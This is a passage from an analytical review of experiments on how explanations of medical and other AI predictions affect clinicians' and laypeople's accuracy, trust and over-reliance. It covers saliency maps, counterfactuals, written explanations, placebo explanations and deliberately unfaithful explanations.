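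A counterfactual might do better because it shows what would have to change as well as where. A map that highlights bone in an elderly patient's X-ray does little to show that the model is reacting to age, whereas a counterfactual might show the bones becoming denser. Clinicians would still need some skill to recognise this, and those in this trial were not radiologists.

### Example images from other patients

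Example images have one clear advantage over generated ones, since an image generator can't have invented the disease they show. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested a display that shows the AI's diagnosis with four X-rays in which physicians had confirmed the same disease. "2-factor" refers to two checks: the AI has to retrieve suitable images, and the physician has to see a resemblance between them and the patient's X-ray.

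The 25 radiologists and 44 other physicians in the study each diagnosed 12 X-rays: three with no AI, three with a prediction alone, three with a prediction and a saliency map, and three with a prediction and example images. The AI was right on two-thirds of the X-rays.

| Display | Correct diagnoses when the AI was right | Correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
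| Prediction alone | 64% | 27% |
| Prediction and saliency map | 65% | 25% |
| Prediction and four example images | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues describe about 70%, with example images, as the highest overall accuracy, but that figure covers only the X-rays the AI got right. Across all X-rays, accuracy works out to about 55% with example images and 52% with the prediction alone. When the AI was right, accuracy was five points higher with example images than with the prediction alone, but the standard error of that difference is around six points, so it could easily be chance.

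The first row of the table is the most useful part of the study because it helps separate overreliance from the difficulty of the X-rays. When the AI was wrong, physicians diagnosed about a quarter of the X-rays correctly whether or not they saw its prediction, so the drop from between 64% and 69% to around 26% mostly reflects harder X-rays. Some overreliance may still have occurred, because physicians chose from 14 possible answers, and a physician who would have been wrong anyway could have adopted the AI's wrong answer without affecting accuracy.

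Saliency maps may have made radiologists less likely to reach the correct diagnosis when the AI was right. In those cases, they were correct about 50% of the time with maps, 60% with the prediction alone and 65% with example images. But they made only about 50 such decisions with each display, so the ten-point difference between maps and the prediction alone amounts to about five diagnoses.

Retrieved images of this kind illustrate the diagnosis, and they would be just as typical of it if the classifier had reached its answer by a shortcut. In contrast, the ten clinicians who estimated fetal age in a study by Nicolson and colleagues saw examples that the model had used in its reasoning. The model compares patches of an ultrasound image with patches from its training images, and the explanation showed the patches that counted most, with saliency maps marking their locations. On average, four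 patches covered 80% of the model's reasoning.

That made the explanation unusually faithful, but it had no clear effect on accuracy. The researchers compared the average error with predictions alone (15.7 days) and with explanations added (14.3 days) as if the two figures came from different people. The same clinicians took part throughout, so the change in each clinician's error gives a better estimate. The average improvement was 1.4 days, with a 95% interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse.

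Clinicians' confidence rose slightly with the explanations, but their agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00 on a five-point scale. They moved their estimates about as far towards the model's as they had without the explanations. None of the changes in trust or reliance was significant. All the clinicians assessed the same 65 images three times, at least a day apart, and saw the explanations only in the third round. The researchers think some clinicians may have become more confident just because they were doing the task for the third time.

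Individual results varied more than the averages suggest. For two clinicians, the average error fell by 7.1 days when they saw explanations. One of them went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98%, and reported that seeing which parts of the image the model used had improved their trust. The other, whose agreement rose only from 29% to 37%, said the model had predicted where to look but was sometimes "completely off".

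The first clinician's improvement is what persuasion would produce when a model is far more accurate than its users. The second clinician may have gained some information, but their estimates could also have moved closer to the model's without getting close enough to count as agreement. The explanations led a third person to lose interest in the model and stop looking at its predictions. Their agreement with the model fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error grew by 4.4 days.

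Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.74), but none of the information collected beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. Counterfactuals might also affect clinicians differently. If half become too trusting and half too sceptical, average acceptance could stay the same.

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians also rated their trust 0.24 points lower when the AI showed how much each feature had contributed than when they used the Centor score, a standard checklist for sore throats. When the AI showed example cases instead, trust did not differ significantly from trust in the checklist. Because the checklist is a familiar tool, the result is little evidence of what adding an explanation to an AI prediction does, but it does show that explanations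 do not automatically raise trust.

### Written explanations for people without medical training

The clearest evidence of persuasion comes from laypeople. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, reports two experiments with a total of 776 participants. In the first, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographed moles was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten of the moles and wrong about two.

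The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see the model's prediction and confidence alone, with a saliency map, with similar images that had the predicted label, or with an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images. The table shows how participants' accuracy changed after they saw the AI's output.

| Display | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
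|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Saliency map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Because there were only two possible answers, accuracy on right predictions equals the rate of accepting them, and a loss of accuracy on wrong predictions equals a rise in accepting them. Acceptance of both right and wrong predictions increases with each row down the table. The extra loss of accuracy on wrong predictions with written explanations, compared with the prediction alone, was statistically significant (p = 0.035). *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the published paper from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, rounds the results for written explanations to a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21%.

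On average, written explanations still raised accuracy most, by 7.7 points against 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was right on five out of six photographs. If people responded the same way to a less accurate model, written explanations would do worse than the prediction alone once the model was right less than about 58% of the time.

The quality of the text seemed to matter little. Three dermatologists had rated all the explanations for correctness and informativeness. Among the poorly rated ones, text still led saliency maps by about 12 points and similar images by about 9 when the AI was right. People who accept a correct prediction because of a poor explanation benefit only by accident. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts even found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

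The text could also mislead without containing invented details. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation supported this by citing the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too. Xu and colleagues found that explanations of wrong predictions often relied on signs that were only partly present or hard to see. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) similarly found that correct explanations can lead people to agree with wrong AI advice.

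GPT-4V was separate from the classifier, so the reasons it gave for a diagnosis could not show how the classifier had reached it. An image generator used to produce counterfactuals can likewise make a wrong prediction look well founded, although a counterfactual computed from the classifier's gradients at least depends on the classifier.

There are also reasons to expect images to persuade less than text. Xu and colleagues suggest that text persuades because it gives a complete story in fluent prose, while a saliency map leaves the user to work out what it means. They also acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. A counterfactual video has no tone of voice, but it does tell a simple story in which the disease and the diagnosis disappear together. Its effect may therefore fall somewhere between that of a saliency map and that of a paragraph of text,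 though no one has compared the three.

### Whether expertise protects clinicians

In the second experiment by Xu and colleagues, 153 primary care physicians looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed the three most likely diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first choice was correct for only 11.5% of photographs. The AI's help raised this by about 21 percentage points on average, and its wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy with any of the four displays. The researchers concluded that physicians' knowledge protects them from the AI's mistakes.

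The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have very little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would count as unaffected, despite following bad advice. Laypeople in the melanoma task started at 69.7%, so wrong predictions could lower their measured accuracy much more.

Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students to try to account for its difficulty. They called participants "deferential" if the AI was also right on every photograph they answered correctly. The proportion of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians.

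But this label does not separate deference from lack of knowledge. Each participant saw about two or three wrong predictions. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each of those photographs would get all of them wrong between 69% and 78% of the time, and so be labelled deferential. Students probably know less about skin disease, so more of them would get the label for the same reason. Lack of knowledge could also explain why the people labelled deferential performed worse before seeing the AI.

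Even so, physicians responded to written explanations differently from laypeople. Their accuracy rose least with text, by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 points with the prediction alone. Zewe reports that clinicians "performed best" with the prediction alone, but the difference between it and text was not significant (p = 0.27), so a safer conclusion is that the explanations brought no measurable benefit beyond the prediction. Physicians' confidence rose significantly only with saliency maps and text, and not with the prediction alone, which came with the largest gain in accuracy.

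Written explanations may have had one benefit. With them, physicians' confidence correlated with their accuracy at 0.49, against 0.08 without AI, and the advantage over the other displays held when the AI was wrong. However, the reported p-value of 0.010 implies about 26 data points for a correlation of this size, which suggests one per physician. If so, the result shows that the more confident physicians were also the more accurate ones. It would not show that each physician was surer of right answers than of wrong ones, which is what would help them recognise their own mistakes.

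If clinicians check an explanation against what they know, as Xu and colleagues propose, they should trust the AI more when its reasons match theirs. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* compared the features clinicians chose to justify their diagnosis with those the AI gave. When clinician and AI agreed on the diagnosis, trust rose with the overlap in their reasons, but the correlation was only 0.087. The link is probably real, because it disappeared when the researchers used trust ratings from a phase without explanations, but it is far too weak to give the firewall theory much support.

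The timing of the AI's output may also matter. Half of the participants in Xu and colleagues' experiments saw it before giving their own answer. Their final accuracy was no different, but the proportion of deferential participants tended to be higher. The largest increase among physicians was 19 percentage points, with written explanations. Columbia DBMI's article presents this as the firewall's weak point. But the 153 physicians were spread over eight groups, so that increase amounts to three or four people.

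The 220 physicians who read chest X-rays are a better test of whether expertise protects against wrong advice, because they usually made the correct diagnosis when the advice was right, which left a lot of room for wrong advice to lower their accuracy. More than half of them were radiologists, but the group as a whole got only a quarter of the cases right after wrong advice. The radiologists rated right advice as much more useful than wrong advice, and the other physicians saw less of a difference, so some of the radiologists' expertise showed in their opinion of the advice. Radiologists may well resist a misleading counterfactual better than laypeople would, but these studies are no reason to assume they are immune.

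### Citations that seem to support the answer

In the 2026 study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians working in dermatology answered 70.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly on their own and 82.6% after seeing a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. Before giving a final answer, they judged whether each cited passage supported the model's answer, whatever they thought of the answer.

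When physicians were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer in 17 of 50 cases (34%) if they thought no citation supported it, and in 93 of 121 cases (77%) if they thought at least one did. When physicians were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they thought no citation supported the model's answer, and in 8 of 23 cases (35%) if they thought at least one did.

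Physicians who saw support switched to the model's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong. Physicians who saw none switched 34% of the time when it was right and 8% of the time when it was wrong. Apparent support was associated with a much greater readiness to accept the answer and, on these small numbers, with a narrower gap between right and wrong answers.

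Chanda and colleagues point out that the study did not randomly assign this support. Physicians rated the citations after seeing the model's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged the passages more generously. Physicians may also have seen support more often on questions where they were unsure of their own answer. Either could have produced the same figures even if the citations persuaded nobody. All participants saw citations, so the study could not compare their effect with that of the answer alone.

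The citations were somewhat informative. In the disagreements described above, physicians found support in them for 71% of the model's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. A physician who switched only when a citation seemed to support the model's answer would have done better than one who switched at random, but would still have accepted nearly half of its wrong answers.

Physicians changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones, 17 of them after wrong advice. In the other six cases, the model's advice must have matched the physician's correct answer, but the physician changed the answer anyway. The paper does not explain why, though an unconvincing citation is one possibility. The usual measures of reliance exclude such cases.

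A cited guideline passage can give physicians medical knowledge they may lack, whereas they must already have that knowledge to interpret a counterfactual. But a radiologist who watches a mass disappear in a counterfactual image may feel that they have verified the finding themselves, as may a dermatologist who reads a relevant cited passage.

### What an explanation adds to the prediction

Most of the harm from wrong advice comes from the advice itself. In Xu and colleagues' melanoma task, laypeople lost 14.6 points with the prediction alone, more than two-thirds of the 21.1 they lost when a text explanation came with it. The table below isolates each explanation's contribution by subtracting the result for a comparison display from the result for the explanation. The row for Jabbour and colleagues uses the standard model in place of right predictions and the biased models in place of wrong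 ones.

| Study | Users | Explanation | Compared with | Effect on accuracy, AI right | Effect on accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Laypeople | Saliency map | Prediction alone | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | Laypeople | Similar images | Prediction alone | +2.3 | −2.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Laypeople | Text | Prediction alone | +4.8 | −6.5 |
| Solomon and colleagues | Physicians | Saliency map | Prediction alone | +1 | −2 |
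| Solomon and colleagues | Physicians | Example images | Prediction alone | +5 | 0 |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians | Saliency map | Prediction alone | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Chest X-ray experiment of 2022 | Physicians | Boxes | Example images | +7.5 | −2.5 |

Among laypeople, each type of explanation raises accuracy when the AI is right by about as much as it lowers accuracy when the AI is wrong. Both effects are smallest for saliency maps, larger for images and largest for text. If the explanations had informed laypeople, the gains would have been larger than the losses. Among clinicians, the gains mostly are larger, which would fit explanations informing them modestly. But the estimates for wrong predictions are based on few decisions, and the X-rays in the study by Solomon and colleagues were so hard that accuracy had little room to fall.

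In the table, saliency maps changed average accuracy by no more than about two points. Cohen and colleagues compared their counterfactual videos with saliency maps but had no condition without an explanation, so radiologists' slightly higher confidence with the videos could mean that the videos raised confidence or that the maps lowered it. The first is more likely if saliency maps generally have so little effect. This inference is loose, because Cohen and colleagues measured confidence while these studies measured accuracy, and because radiologists may do worse with maps than other physicians do. Solomon and colleagues found some sign of that difference, but their numbers were small.

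## Experiments that alter the explanation itself

Comparing clinicians' decisions with and without an explanation can show that the explanation changes them, but not whether its content is responsible. Researchers can test the content by keeping the display format the same and changing the content, for instance by removing the information about the model or making it false.

If a placebo explanation moves clinicians as much as the real one does, information about the model cannot be what moved them. The effect of an explanation on how often clinicians accept predictions splits into two parts:

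$$\text{real} - \text{none} = (\text{placebo} - \text{none}) + (\text{real} - \text{placebo})$$

The first bracket is the effect of any display that looks like an explanation, and the second is what the real content adds. With no explanation, the hypothetical radiologist accepts 80% of right predictions and 40% of wrong ones. If a real video and a placebo both raise these rates to 90% and 57%, the second bracket is zero for both kinds of prediction. If the real video instead gives 90% and 35%, its content has helped the radiologist reject wrong predictions.

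If clinicians respond differently to the real explanation than to the placebo, the real one may be informing them, or it may only be more convincing and raise their acceptance of correct and incorrect predictions alike. Distinguishing the two requires predictions that are known to be right or wrong, which several of the experiments below lack.

### Reasons without content

The idea of a placebo explanation goes back to an experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% agreed when the researcher's only reason was "because I have to make copies".

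In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same thing with software. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to use a nutrition app to plan meals for an imagined mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app still recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones that described the calculation and the app's level of certainty, and ten saw placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

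Two of the people who saw no explanation agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw placebos and all ten who saw real explanations. Nobody without an explanation chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. The groups were so small that, if placebos had no effect, a split as uneven as four to none would still occur about 9% of the time.

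The placebo also had some content, because it included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise rather than to the mere form of an explanation. A placebo in a medical study could have the same flaw if its caption implied that the model had double-checked its finding.

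Few researchers have used placebos since, and *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) calls them underutilised. The studies it reviews found different effects. In one, placebos strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier compared with no explanation. In another, they raised trust only when participants thought the explanation came from a human. The paper also reports that people solving chess puzzles did better on tests when given explanations they could act on than when given placebos, so the content of an explanation can matter when people can use it.

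Empty explanations can even make people less likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested plausible but unfaithful explanations, which they call bogus, on people guessing whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Fewer of the people who saw bogus explanations followed the AI, and participants tended to stick with their own intuitions.

An explanation that looks wrong can also lower trust. In an image-classification experiment, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019, *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*) found that people underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to them. Random blotches would therefore make a poor placebo for a counterfactual video, because clinicians would distrust them for looking wrong and the real video could outperform them just by looking better. A fair placebo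 has to be as plausible as the real explanation and differ only in what it reveals about the model.

### Explanations built to mislead

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built explanations that hid a model's faults. The model predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which facts such a model should use. The students most wanted it to consider previous jail terms and missed court dates, and to leave out race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then wrote the model to do the opposite, using if-then rules, and wrote three explanations of it in the same form.

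Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The middle column of the table shows how often each set of rules gave the same answer as the model, a measure called fidelity.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules, with race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
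| Explanation with race, gender and the two facts students wanted | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two facts students wanted | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the difference between 70% and 88% could be chance, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is far too large for that.

High fidelity did not protect the students because it concerns the model's answers and not its reasons. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two measurements, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that are always equal. The model *B* uses only the second, and the explanation *E* uses only the first:

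$$B = 1 \text{ if } x_2 \ge 0, \qquad E = 1 \text{ if } x_1 \ge 0$$

The explanation and the model agree on every case, so fidelity is perfect, but the explanation is based on the wrong measurement. In the bail records, the remaining facts together predicted race and gender well enough for the misleading rules to match the model nearly every time.

Features of chest X-rays are correlated too. Consider a hypothetical classifier that reports pneumothorax only because it detects a chest tube. An image generator that has learned that tubes and trapped air often appear together might remove both at once. The classifier's score would fall, so the counterfactual would be valid. But a clinician who saw the lung re-expand could wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the lung's appearance, even though no one intended to deceive them.

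The students rightly rejected the model whenever they saw race and gender in the explanation. But they wrongly assumed that the explanation listed the features the model used, despite a warning in the instructions that it showed only correlations. Because they knew what a good model ought to use, they found the misleading version more convincing. Another six students could explore the model through an interactive tool, and only one of them trusted the model. That is encouraging, but six people are very few, and such a tool helps only those who think to ask about race.

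### When the picture matches what doctors know

The law students could not tell that the rules were unfaithful. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) gave participants information about faithfulness and tested whether they used it. The 22 doctors and 22 computer science students imagined advising an organisation on whether to adopt models that tell pneumonia from pneumothorax on chest X-rays.

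Each explanation consisted of a heat map and a score for the map's faithfulness. The researchers drew the maps themselves in a graphics program to highlight either the relevant part of the lung or an irrelevant area, and they set the scores close to 0 or close to 1. Every participant saw all four combinations, each presented as a different model with 97% accuracy. Participants rated each model from −2 (reject it) to 2 (recommend it).

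| Change in the explanation | Effect on doctors' trust | Effect on students' trust |
|---|---|---|
| Map matches medical knowledge, faithfulness high | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| Map matches medical knowledge, faithfulness low | +1.11 | 0 |
| Faithfulness rises from low to high, map matches | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| Faithfulness rises from low to high, map does not match | +0.11 | +0.09 |

Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on whether an explanation matches what they know, while laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The doctors' results support the first claim well, but the students' results give the second little support. Neither effect of faithfulness on the students was significant, and the larger was less than half the corresponding effect on the doctors. A control task on telling male from female butterflies provides better evidence for the second claim. The doctors had no training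 in this task, so they were the laypeople. Their trust was 0.45 and 0.80 points higher with faithful explanations, though only the 0.80-point difference remained significant after correction for the study's 36 tests.

The second row of the table is about as close to pure persuasion as these experiments come. A map with a faithfulness score near zero contains almost no information about the model, so whether it highlights the lung or the shoulder should not affect the doctors' trust. They still trusted the model 1.11 points more when the map looked right, which is about 60% of the effect the same change had with a faithful map.

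The doctors gave the score some weight. When the map looked right, high faithfulness added 0.82 points, which just missed significance after correction (p = 0.0026, against a threshold of about 0.0014). They may also have had trouble with an unfamiliar number. One doctor found the heat maps "more important than any F value stats" (the F value is the score). In a hospital, clinicians would probably see the map without a score that could give them reason to doubt it.

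Adding such a score to clinical software would only partly solve the problem. Han and colleagues define it as the share of slightly altered inputs on which a simple model based on the explanation gives about the same output as the classifier. This is a local version of fidelity, and Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that an explanation can match a model's outputs while naming the wrong features.

### Good explanations of wrong predictions

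Unlike these three experiments on misleading or empty explanations, *Fool Me Once?*, a preregistered experiment from 2024, shows whether people can recognise a particular wrong diagnosis. Kayser and colleagues asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge AI advice on 80 chest X-rays each. The participants had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

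Participants saw 20 X-rays with the advice alone, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. They believed they were using four different AI systems, but one classifier produced all the advice. The team selected cases so that the advice was right 70% of the time. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that also fixes the AI's accuracy, because when an AI is nearly always right, explanations that only persuade people to accept its advice can appear to help them.

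Three radiologists judged whether each piece of advice was right and rated the correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. When the advice was wrong, they rated how well the explanation picked out findings relevant to the suggested diagnosis, so an explanation of a wrong diagnosis could receive a high rating. Dividing the ratings at the median gives four kinds of case, since right and wrong advice can each come with a high-rated or low-rated explanation.

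| Kind of case | Advice | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Rated low | The AI suggests atelectasis, and the poor explanations help participants notice the error |
| Confusing | Right | Rated low | The AI identifies aspiration (inhaled food or fluid), but participants do worse than with the advice alone |
| Misleading | Wrong | Rated high | The AI suggests bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, and the explanations lead participants to agree |
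| Convincing | Right | Rated high | The AI identifies pneumonia, and participants are usually right, especially with text |

Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. The average conceals effects in opposite directions.

Written explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI. When the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with saliency maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with text and maps together. In misleading cases, they were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI with text than with no explanation. In confusing cases, this tendency to agree helped them, and they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with maps.

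Overall, participants agreed with 67.3% of the advice when it came with text and with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. If acceptance of wrong advice rose by about seven points, acceptance of right advice can have risen by only about two. This estimate is rough because the accuracy figures come from a statistical model, but it suggests that text made participants more willing to accept advice and slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong.

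The effect of saliency maps depended more on what they showed. In confusing and misleading cases, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with maps than with the advice alone. In revealing and convincing cases, the combination of map and text did best, though the paper reports the combination's advantage over the advice alone as 6.3 points in one place and 4.3 in another. Some of the study's effects lost significance after correction for multiple tests, but the benefit of the combination remained significant.

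Adding a map to the text more likely helped because it gave people something to check the text against than because they spent longer on each case. They took 43.1 seconds per case with both and 42.8 seconds with text alone.

Participants were therefore using the content of the explanations, which they could not have done with a placebo. When the content looked poor, they doubted the advice. This counts as an information effect only if poor explanations tend to accompany wrong advice, as they did for this classifier. But the team chose cases to spread the ratings evenly, so misleading and confusing cases were probably more common in the experiment than in the classifier's normal output. With a more natural mix, the combined display might have helped overall.

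The team did not assign good and bad explanations at random. When a wrong suggestion of pneumonia gets a well-rated explanation, pneumonia may be hard to rule out on that X-ray even without the explanation. Comparing displays within the same kind of case reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the radiologists rated each X-ray's map and text separately, so the same X-ray could fall into different groups for different displays.

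The misleading cases matter most for counterfactuals. Radiologists rated the explanations in these cases as good because they pointed to findings relevant to the diagnosis, but the explanations still led people to a wrong answer. The ratings measured clinical correctness, not faithfulness. Nobody tested whether the maps or the text reflected how the classifier reached its output, and the text came from a network that learned its wording from radiologists' reports.

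A perfectly faithful explanation could still mislead. If a real shadow leads a classifier to the wrong diagnosis, a faithful counterfactual will make that shadow fade. The clinician then sees a real abnormality disappear along with the wrong diagnosis. More faithful counterfactuals would not prevent such errors, though they would help with errors that come from chest tubes and other shortcuts.

Participants did not notice which displays helped them. On average, they ranked text explanations first and saliency maps last, below having no explanation. They guessed that the system with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate.

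### Whether pictures persuade by themselves

Text persuaded these participants more than maps did, and the same was true of the laypeople in Xu and colleagues' melanoma experiment. Many people would have expected maps to persuade more, partly because of a well-known claim about brain scans.

In *Seeing is believing* (2007), McCabe and Castel gave 156 students short, invented news articles with flawed reasoning. One argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because both activities activate the same part of the brain. Some articles came with a brain image, some with a bar graph and some with no picture. The brain image only repeated what was in the text, but students rated the scientific reasoning highest in the articles that included it.

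In a second experiment, 128 students gave higher ratings with a brain image than with a more abstract map of brain activity, though the difference (*t* = 1.85) is statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test. In a third, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans to detect lies and agreed with its conclusion more when it included a brain image. The effects in the three experiments were small to medium, at 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations.

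In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) repeated the third experiment ten times, with 1,971 people in total. After combining their results with the original data, they estimated that a brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95% interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 originally. The wording of an article seemed to matter more. In the same paper, adding neuroscience language to bad explanations raised their ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. Hook and Farah came to a similar view in a separate 2013 study. According to Munoz, they thought neuroscience might have a special power to persuade, but not necessarily because of the images.

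This history is a reason not to assume that a realistic video of a shrinking tumour is persuasive. The claim about brain images also had a plausible explanation, that a picture gives an abstract process a physical basis, and scholars in several fields repeated and exaggerated the claim before anyone had replicated the finding.

The replications are an equally poor reason to assume that counterfactuals are harmless. Michael and colleagues suggest that a technical picture has little influence on people who cannot connect it with anything they know, and few of their readers would have known what activity in the frontal lobes looks like. Radiologists know a great deal about chest X-rays. The video also shows the patient being diagnosed, whereas the brain image accompanied an article about other people. In the study by Han and colleagues, doctors responded strongly to a map that fitted their knowledge,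 even when the score next to it marked it as unfaithful.

### Scrambling the classifier

Some explanations may be unintentional placebos because they would look much the same whatever the model had learned. The randomised-weight check can detect this without human participants. It randomises the classifier's weights layer by layer and measures how soon the explanation stops resembling the original.

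Cohen and colleagues took the check from a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that visually convincing maps could depend only weakly on the network. They applied it to 40 chest X-rays, ranking the pixels in each map by importance and correlating the rankings from before and after the network was scrambled. The correlation fell fastest for the Latent Shift map and stayed high for guided backpropagation. A clinician reassured by a guided backpropagation map would therefore have been looking mostly at the structure of the X-ray and only a little at what the classifier had learned.

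Latent Shift's result shows that its map depends on the classifier, which rules out that kind of accidental placebo, but an uninformative method could also pass this check easily. If a method used the classifier's weights only to seed random noise, scrambling the first layer would change its map completely. It would beat every real method on this check, even though its map would show nothing about which features the classifier uses.

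The team also ran the check on the still map, not the video. The map shows how much each pixel changes, but not whether the change looks like disease. A scrambled classifier still has a gradient, and the decoder will still turn a small step along it into something like a chest X-ray. The resulting video could differ completely from the original, pixel by pixel, yet convince a radiologist just as well. This is one reason to consider using such videos as placebos in a trial.

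Most importantly, the check compares a trained classifier with a scrambled one, whereas a clinician has to tell the trained classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones. The same weights produce both, so an explanation can depend entirely on those weights and still look the same for a tumour and a false alarm. Only a test with readers can show whether they see a difference, and the two radiologists who rated the Latent Shift videos were too few to settle that question.

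## Tests of what people learned about the model

If a clinician has learned something about a model from an explanation, they should be able to apply it to cases the explanation did not cover. Some researchers therefore test whether people can predict the model's output rather than whether they trust it. In forward prediction, they show people a new case and ask what the model will output. In counterfactual prediction, they ask how the output would change if something in the case were different, for instance if a chest tube were removed from the X-ray. Planted-cue tests take more preparation because researchers must first train a model to rely on a false cue, such as the tube. They then check whether people who view the model's explanations discover that it relies on the cue.

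Prediction questions are easy to mark because running the model gives the right answer, without the need for a biopsy. People's opinions of explanations cannot replace these tests. *Fool Me Once?* cites Hase and colleagues (2020), who found that people's preferences among explanations did not correlate with how well they could predict the model's output.

A counterfactual can also reveal the model's prediction, as the slider in the *GANterfactual* study may have done. A stricter test would ask participants to predict the model's output for a new X-ray without an explanation.

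### Prediction scores and trust side by side

*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) measured both prediction and trust for each participant. In its two online experiments, one model predicted whether a person earned less than $50,000 a year, and the other predicted whether an employee would leave a company. Each counterfactual explained the model's confidence by showing a change that would raise or lower it without altering the model's answer, much as some Latent Shift videos lower the score without crossing the threshold. In one example, the model's confidence that a service worker had a low income was 57.8%, and it would have been 30.1% for an otherwise identical manager.

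Each experiment split 90 participants equally into three groups, which saw no explanation, a table of counterfactual examples, or graphs of how the model's confidence varied with one feature. Each of the ten questions described three people for whom the model had given the same answer, and asked participants to choose the person for whom the model was most confident. Participants gained one point for a correct choice, lost two for a wrong one, and scored zero for "I don't have enough information to decide". They then rated their trust in the model on a ten-point scale covering eight qualities, such as reliability and safety.

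The table shows effect sizes from an earlier version of the paper, *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022). An effect size of 0 means neither group tended to score higher, and 1 means everyone in one group outscored everyone in the other.

| Comparison | Income: prediction score | Income: trust | Employees: prediction score | Employees: trust |
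|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table against no explanation | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Graph against no explanation | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Graph against table | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.26 | 0.03 (not significant) | not significant |

Counterfactuals helped participants predict the model and raised their trust in it, but not in proportion. Predictions improved more in the employee experiment than in the income experiment, while trust rose more in one comparison and less in the other. The published paper does not report the correlation between individuals' prediction scores and their trust, so the people who came to trust the model may not have been the ones who learned to predict it.

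In the income experiment, the group shown graphs scored higher than the group shown tables on both trust and prediction, by nearly the same amount (effects of 0.26 and 0.23). Only the trust difference was reported as significant, which would suggest persuasion, but this contrast probably comes from the way the analysis counted answers. With 30 people in each group, an effect of 0.26 would have a p-value of about 0.08. The published paper gives less than 0.001, which fits a test that treated each person's eight trust ratings as if they came from eight people. If each person is counted once, neither difference is significant. In the 2022 version, the researchers suggested that the graph group trusted the model more because its members had done slightly better at prediction, but in the published paper they mention only that participants' prior knowledge may have played a part.

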